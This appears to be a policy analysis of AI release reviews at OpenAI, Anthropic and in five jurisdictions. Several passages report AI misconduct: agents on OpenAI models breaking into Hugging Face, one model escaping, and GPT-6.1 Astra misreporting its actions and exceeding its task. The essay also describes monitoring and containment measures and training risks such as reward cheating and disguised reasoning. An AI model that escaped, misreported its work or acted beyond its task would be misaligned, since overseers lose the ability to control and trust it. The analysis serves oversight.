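Some expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. The company gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to the testers' vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

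OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' unease would probably fail the foreseeability test proposed earlier, because they did not say who would object or why. But OpenAI could easily have followed it up. The company described its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on subjective impressions, but it could also have asked the testers what felt off, or extended the trial and asked users about the advice they had received. Users who like an answer during a short A/B test may think differently a month later, for example if it encouraged them to quit their job.

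OpenAI promised several changes to its launch reviews:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Some users would be able to try a model and comment on it before the launch.
- Testers' impressions from talking to a model would carry more weight.
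- Launch reviews would include tests for sycophancy.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

The first change matters most because it gives a tester's judgment some weight even when a metric is favourable. But all of these changes concern how a new model behaves. They did not require anyone to ask how users would feel about losing an old one, and just over three months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu.

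### After the Hugging Face break-in

A review just before launch comes too late if a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

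OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first changes the company made. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened the isolation of its research systems from the internet.

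In the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because OpenAI's figure does not cover all of its computing.

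By November, OpenAI had divided a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. It states that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group must review.

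OpenAI also changed who its safety staff report to. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report on the July reorganisation, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety after Johannes Heidecke left. Her department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers earlier input into model development, product design and launches. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and objections to it, so an objection may not reach anyone above her.

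In August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. The changes it has described mostly deal with containing and monitoring models. They make a model less likely to escape during a test, but launch teams still do not have to predict how a rival or a ministry will react to a release.

California has sued OpenAI over these events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If Bonta is right about the company's priorities, another stage of review would help only if the reviewers were willing to delay a launch.

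### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the start of September, OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra for release, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this required stronger safeguards. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

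OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not name them. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also went beyond its task without asking first.

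The model was better in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", meaning it gave up less often when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the faults, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions. Jain said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

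According to press accounts, researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. The accounts quote Jain on the reasons for the decision but don't identify who made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his delegate would have decided after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The accounts mention neither that group nor the board's committee, so it is unclear whether the formal process stopped the launch or managers abandoned the launch before the process finished. OpenAI has published no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

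The case looks like a success for the rule OpenAI adopted after the sycophancy update, since deception and overstepping are problems of behaviour. However, it was an easier case than the one that prompted the rule. In April 2025 the metrics were good and only the testers were uneasy, while in September 2026 at least two evaluations were also bad. A stricter test would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because its testers objected, even though all the metrics looked good.

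OpenAI also gave up relatively little by shelving the model. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that, according to a spokesperson, others would follow soon. Without the release, the company therefore still had a new flagship and a full range of products. The announcement was awkward because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but a launch would have been awkward too, because the company had paused training of its most capable models days earlier over an incident. It is unknown whether either consideration affected the decision.

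OpenAI may still release the model, or a corrected version of it, although several newspapers described the model as scrapped or cancelled. In November the company wrote of holding back models like it "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

### Clauses about rivals' conduct

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. All three companies have at some point addressed this problem in their frameworks.

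Under a clause OpenAI adopted in April 2025, it may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are more restrictive than Fortune (2025) suggests in its report that the company would even consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

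Anthropic used to promise in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company limited that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

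Google DeepMind has taken a vaguer position, warning in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer may achieve little by stopping alone. If attackers can already use a rival's weakly safeguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model mostly inconvenience its honest users. A developer that stops may also lose the revenue and the access to advanced models that its safety research depends on, and let the least careful company determine how fast the field moves. The previous section's calculation of what happens when a rival releases a similar model supports part of this argument.

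The case against them is that each exception can justify the next. Suppose that developers A, B and C all have safeguards that stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and that attackers always use the least protected model. A fourth developer, D, releases a similar model that stops only 70%. The others then respond in turn:

| Developer | Cites | Attempts that succeed before | Attempts that succeed after |
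|---|---|---|---|
| C | D, at 30% | 5% | 25% |
| B | C, at 25% | 5% | 20% |
| A | B, at 20% | 5% | 15% |

Each developer stays more protective than the one it cites, and none of them adds to the risk, because attackers are using D's model anyway. Each could therefore meet the conditions in OpenAI's clause. But if a government then forces D to withdraw its model, attackers move to C's, where 25% of their attempts succeed, compared with 5% if no developer had relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions don't include an expiry, but a developer could limit this danger by making every exception expire when the model that justified it is withdrawn or improved.

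Anthropic's condition is weak in a different way, because if two companies are level, neither has a significant lead and neither is bound to pause, however dangerous their models are. The promise applies mainly when one company is far ahead, which is when pausing would hurt its competitive position least. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it is small.

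Both companies have gone further than these clauses suggest. OpenAI paused in September without knowing what its rivals were doing, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents. Neither pause lasted long enough to show what the companies would do if pausing threatened their market position.

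Under the clauses, reviewers consider rivals only after those rivals have acted. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor released a model, but it does not have to estimate how that competitor would respond if OpenAI lowered its own safeguards. OpenAI considered a similar question in 2023, when it commissioned the forecasts of acceleration risk for GPT-4.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring every developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed an agreed capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes these common standards as a way to keep more careful companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

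A shared threshold would remove the excuse that nobody else is being careful, provided developers could verify each other's compliance. Verification would be difficult if the threshold were based on perplexity. InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

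### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a stricter review for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent.

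In a safety case, developers use test results as evidence in an argument. They start with a claim, such as "this training run will not give the model unauthorised access to the internet", divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. A reader can then see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. A safety case resembles an assumption register, except that developers also have to show how the smaller claims together justify the main claim.

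The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the evidence and precautions OpenAI has in mind. Developers would:

- search training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating, and penalise models that use them
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set threshold
- hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning
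- have models from the current run attack the systems meant to contain them
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, describes safety principles that OpenAI has proposed for training frontier AI. Several senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

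The veto is the strongest part of the proposal, because a single doubtful manager could stop a run the others wanted. If each of three reviewers independently missed 30% of dangerous runs, all three would miss only 2.7%. But they would all read the same document, written by people who want the run to continue, so a misleading case might persuade all of them. Vetoes would also stop some safe runs. Three reviewers with the error rate from the earlier five-reviewer example would stop 27% of them, fewer than the five would.

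All the reviewers on that list work for OpenAI, and at least two of them lead the research they would have to stop. Linking their performance reviews to safety would help, but only if safety counted for as much as a successful model. Someone outside the research organisation could strengthen the case by writing the best argument against it before the managers decide.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Readers would need to see a safety case, or at least an outside assessment of one, to judge whether it contained a real argument or only a longer set of test results.

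### Reactions and alternatives in a safety case

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, so they would not apply to a release decision. Safety cases can cover releases, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and treats deployment as a matter of degree, from giving certain users access to publishing the weights.

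Even a good safety case for a release would cover other people's reactions only where they affect safety. It would have to cover attackers, who adapt to safeguards, but it could omit a government that might ban the model, since a banned model harms nobody. A safety case for the hypothetical release of a flaw-finding model to 50 security firms would therefore leave out many of the reactions to it.

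| Claim | Does a safety case need it? | Does a decision review need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public version does not help people write attacks | Yes | Yes |
| No outsider gains access through the 50 firms | Yes | Yes |
| Software makers fix the worst flaws within 60 days | Only if the safety argument relies on the repairs | Yes |
| No rival releases a comparable model within the 60 days | Only if the safety argument relies on the head start | Yes |
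| No government stops the general release | No | Yes |
| No other plan would leave fewer flaws exposed | No | Yes |

Some industries require companies to consider alternatives in their safety cases. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they have to weigh further precautions against their cost. An AI developer working to that standard would have to explain why it had not added another filter or restricted access further. But it would not have to consider whether it could protect the same software without releasing the model, for example by searching for the flaws itself.

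A developer could widen the safety case by changing its main claim from "this release is acceptably safe" to "this release is the best available way to get the worst flaws fixed". The new claim would rely partly on forecasts, which are harder to support with evidence. Engineers can test a filter thousands of times, but even the best forecasting method in Green's experiments on conflicts was often wrong. If reviewers demanded the same standard of proof for forecasts as for the filter, they would never approve a release. If they lowered the standard to suit the forecasts, they might start accepting weaker evidence about the filter. It would be safer to require a safety case first, then review the rest of the decision in a separate document that labels forecasts clearly and names the person responsible for comparing the alternatives.

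## How do governments review a developer's model before release?

A developer's internal reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the model, and outside scrutiny before release is still limited. Of the five jurisdictions compared here, only China requires developers to get approval before a public launch. The others rely on voluntary access, developers' reports on their own models, or powers that officials can use after release. None of them requires a developer to forecast how rivals or other governments will react, or to compare the release with alternatives.

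| | Trigger | Evidence supplied | Time allowed | Power to stop a release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The developer opts in, and a classified benchmark finds advanced cyber capability | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | None in the executive order | Neither the rules nor the results |
| United Kingdom | The developer agrees to testing | Access to the model | Whatever the two sides agree | None | Some test results and an overview of trends |
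| European Union | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | A report on risks and safeguards | No waiting period | The Commission can require a restriction or withdrawal | Summaries, in some cases |
| China | A public service could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment, including test results | No fixed limit | The regulator can withhold approval | A list of approved services |
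| California | A developer deploys a new frontier model | A published framework and a report on the model | No waiting period | None | Both documents, with some passages removed |

### The United States

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it early.

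The 30 days come before those partners get the model, and the order sets no waiting period between then and public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*). The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming, and it rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. The benchmark doesn't cover biological or chemical capabilities.

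In the hypothetical release of a flaw-finding model, officials would see the model before the 50 security firms did, and might help choose the firms. Making the firms wait a month could do some harm. The plan was to release the model once 800 flaws were fixed, which would take the firms 160 days, and a rival was due to launch on day 180. If the firms start on day 30 instead, software makers will have fixed only 750 flaws when the rival launches, and the exposure rises from 4,000 to 6,250 flaw-days. Officials could avoid this by passing on the flaws they find during their 30 days with the model. The order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse that could help, since its job is to confirm flaws and coordinate repairs.

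The government held back the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the order does not provide for. On 26 June, two weeks after the government's directive on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request probably did less damage than the Fable 5 directive, because few customers could have come to depend on GPT-5.6 before the request was made. This is a good reason for governments to raise objections before a launch instead of after it.

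Agencies designed the voluntary framework within their 60-day deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers advanced closed models and exempts open ones. The sources also said that a company's employees face limits on using a model during the 30-day review. If the sources are right, a developer's own engineers could lose a month of testing the safeguards. Open models, whose releases are the hardest to reverse, would also fall outside the framework.

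### The American testing centre

The centre that tests frontier models for the Commerce Department is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The executive order doesn't name the centre.

The centre is in a weak position to do this work. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, relays reports that days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the centre to stop issuing public assessments of models.

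Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had altered a finding.

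Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Thirty days may be enough to run a cyber capability benchmark, but testers would need longer to read what thousands of agents did.

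### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' cooperation, but it has about eight times the American centre's budget and publishes far more. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of tests in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Testers found some way to bypass every system's safeguards. But the safeguards were improving, as the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute made no policy recommendations.

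On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists them, and five bear directly on release:

- The state has no statutory power to get access to a model.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
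- Developers don't have to complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before they deploy a high-risk system.
- Officials lack powers to restrict or halt an unsafe deployment.
- There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

The committee also found no agreed definition of unacceptable harm, which may be the most basic gap. Developers told MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it, so two companies could both keep that promise while accepting very different risks.

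The committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' limit. AISI's testers would have less reason to soften a finding, because the regulator would be responsible for stopping a launch.

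The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that good safeguards would encourage businesses to adopt it. But the estimate doesn't show how much regulation would contribute. The committee argues that some companies, particularly small ones, hold back because they don't trust the technology, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

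The Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists his four proposed safeguards, which include transparency about risks and independent assessment of how companies manage them. The four safeguards do not include a power to delay a release, which the Commons committee wanted.

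### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will.

A developer can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that follows the Code must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office. It may release the model on the day it submits the report. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith,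 the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any in the American order, but the Commission will probably use them after a release, since developers don't have to wait for its answer. Acting then may be soon enough for a hosted model, but it is too late for published weights.

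### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer a generative AI service to the public to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the service needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews it before launch and publishes lists of approved services. The rules set no deadline for this review. They don't apply to companies that only use a model internally or offer it abroad.

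Companies test their services against a national standard that covers 31 risks, including content that threatens the state, discrimination and violations of people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Other governments could sensibly adopt the last limit, because it measures the harm that safeguards do to ordinary users.

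The standard deals mostly with what a model says, and much less with whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. So a government that can block releases may not examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. The Chinese government can stop a chatbot from launching because of its political answers, while American officials may know more about a model's ability to attack networks but have no clear legal power to block its release.

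### California and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives officials no power to approve a model.

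In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend this approach because disclosure should give lawmakers better evidence for later laws. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A year after the law passed, some basic questions about its implementation were still open, including how detailed a developer's framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of the people who worked on that assessment have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it.

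The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But if a developer's own framework is too lax, an audit against it may only confirm that the company followed it. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

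### Do governments ask about reactions or alternatives?

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering how others will react to a release. Developers gather information beyond their test results to estimate the model's risk, and this information may include market analyses and forecasts of general trends. However, they could conclude that attackers will misuse the model without considering whether a rival will bring its own launch forward.

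In China, whether a service needs approval depends on its possible effect on public opinion, but the tests examine the model's answers, not how people respond to them. Under the American order, officials and developers together choose partners for early access based on whether they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Nobody has to compare early access with another way of protecting that infrastructure.

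An early review can give officials a chance to object to a release before the developer announces it, but only if the developer hears from those with the power to act. The US government helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and raised no clear objection, yet other officials forced the model offline three days after launch. A good result from the testers doesn't commit anyone else, so a developer should ask which department could restrict the model and seek its view in writing.

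Governments have good reasons not to let officials judge every part of a release decision. Officials have no special knowledge of whether customers will like a product, and a company should be free to make a commercial mistake at its own expense. Government review is easier to justify when other people would bear the harm, for instance if a release would lead rivals to skip safety tests. A government could then require the developer to describe how others are likely to react to the release and at least one safer alternative, but leave the decision to the developer. US environmental law similarly requires federal agencies to describe the effects of their plans and the alternatives, but lets the agencies decide.

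### Secrecy and discretion

The US government has a reasonable case for keeping its test methods secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, and attackers could learn which weaknesses most worried the government. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified.

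De Mooy also objects to keeping everything else secret. For decades, US export controls on encryption and computing hardware used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them even though the government's methods of assessment remained classified. A published threshold for AI would be less exact. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure, but developers can stay just below a limit, and later training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy suggests using a computing threshold only as a first screen, together with tests of what the model can do.

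She also wants a fixed end to each review. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay to gather more evidence, and explain their choice in writing. The developer could appeal the decision, and could go ahead with the release if officials hadn't decided in time. The government could do all this without revealing any test questions.

Without such rules, officials have very wide discretion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration doesn't seem to know what it would require of a company before accepting a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who lets one party's committee use a new model before an election and refuses the other party's. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access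 to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute raised a similar worry about companies in conflict with the administration. Both are warnings about what could happen, not evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. But such evidence would be difficult to find if it existed, because the government has published no criteria for choosing the approximately 100 organisations that have early access.

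Critics also say that secrecy favours large companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that officials had previewed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. If the framework really exempts open models and covers only the most advanced closed ones, most of those developers have nothing to comply with now. The secrecy disadvantages a small company approaching the frontier, because it has to plan a launch without seeing rules that its larger competitors have seen. A large company can also withstand a month's delay more easily.

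### The case against mandatory approval

The Center for American Progress argues that the US already has a de facto licensing system. The order created a voluntary review, the Fable 5 directive showed what could happen to a developer that displeased the government, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 when officials asked. OpenAI had good reason to agree, but its agreement doesn't prove that the government would have punished a refusal.

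The government's legal power to require a review before release is doubtful. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a mandatory permit would need to be authorized by statute, and that courts would otherwise quickly block it. Export controls are an awkward substitute. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department could not easily have put the models on its list of controlled items, because it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Still, a company about to launch a model would gain little from winning in court months later.

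Opponents of mandatory approval say voluntary testing makes it unnecessary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to models since 2024. It cites a proposal that developers share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It also warns that a later administration would inherit any power to block releases and could use it for political ends.

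The order set up much the same kind of voluntary system, with no formal approval power, but within ten days officials had used export controls to stop a release. The danger of political misuse is a strong argument against giving officials unlimited discretion, but it also applies to informal pressure. A company that loses a licence under a statute at least has a written decision to challenge in court.

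A licensing requirement could also restrict free speech. American courts generally let the government license speech only if the law sets clear standards and provides for prompt decisions and judicial review. If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, Congress would have to include those safeguards in the licensing law.

Another objection is that review delays release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. If closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, as UK testers estimated, a 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. A developer that kept working on its next model during the review would lose less than this, though a longer review would increase the loss. A firm time limit would address much of this objection.

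Supporters of mandatory review reply that a voluntary system fails when review is most needed, because the developer with the weakest safeguards may also be the one that declines to take part. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Several bills would regulate frontier models more formally, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would subject developers to audits and security tests.

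Lawmakers who want a time limit also have to decide what happens when it runs out. De Mooy's rule, under which the developer may then go ahead, protects companies from an agency that delays out of caution or spite. The rule suits hosted models, which the developer can withdraw if a later test goes badly. A mistake with published weights could be permanent, and an agency with $10 million a year might well run out of time. A law could therefore let officials extend the review once, for published weights only, if they state in writing what they still need to find out.

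## How do governments review their own AI deployments and interventions?

Governments usually have to assess an AI system before using it in their own offices, but they may not have to publish any assessment when they restrict a company's chips or models on security grounds.

### What American agencies must do

The main US rule on federal agencies' own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in April 2025 to replace a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. It covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use, except in national security systems. Agencies were still applying it in August 2026.

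The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits or identifying criminal suspects. An agency can decide that a particular system is not high-impact if it explains why in writing.

Before it uses a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers:

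- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data
- the possible effects on the public of using AI, and of not using it
- the costs and any savings
- the dates and events that will trigger a reassessment
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

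Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate.

This is closer to a decision review than the AI developers' frameworks are, because the agency has to compare the system with carrying on as before. But the agency doesn't have to compare the system with other improvements, such as a shorter form or more caseworkers, or forecast how people will adapt to it. Monitoring should pick up changes in how people use the system, but by then the agency may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work.

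An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer has to review each waiver every year and report it to OMB. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency should still follow the rules where it can.

### Do agencies comply?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, but some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed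 the independent review. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined federal agencies' 2025 AI inventories, which listed more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risks. This figure doesn't show how many systems went untested, because an agency may have run a test without recording it, but the public could not check whether it had.

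Agencies can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but that agencies had decided were not. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had put in the Biden administration's equivalent category but not in the new one. For more than half of those, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

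Some of these judgments are surely right, since a general office assistant doesn't need to meet the same standard as software that selects people for investigation. But the test is hard to apply when an official reads an AI summary before deciding. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, this holds only if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

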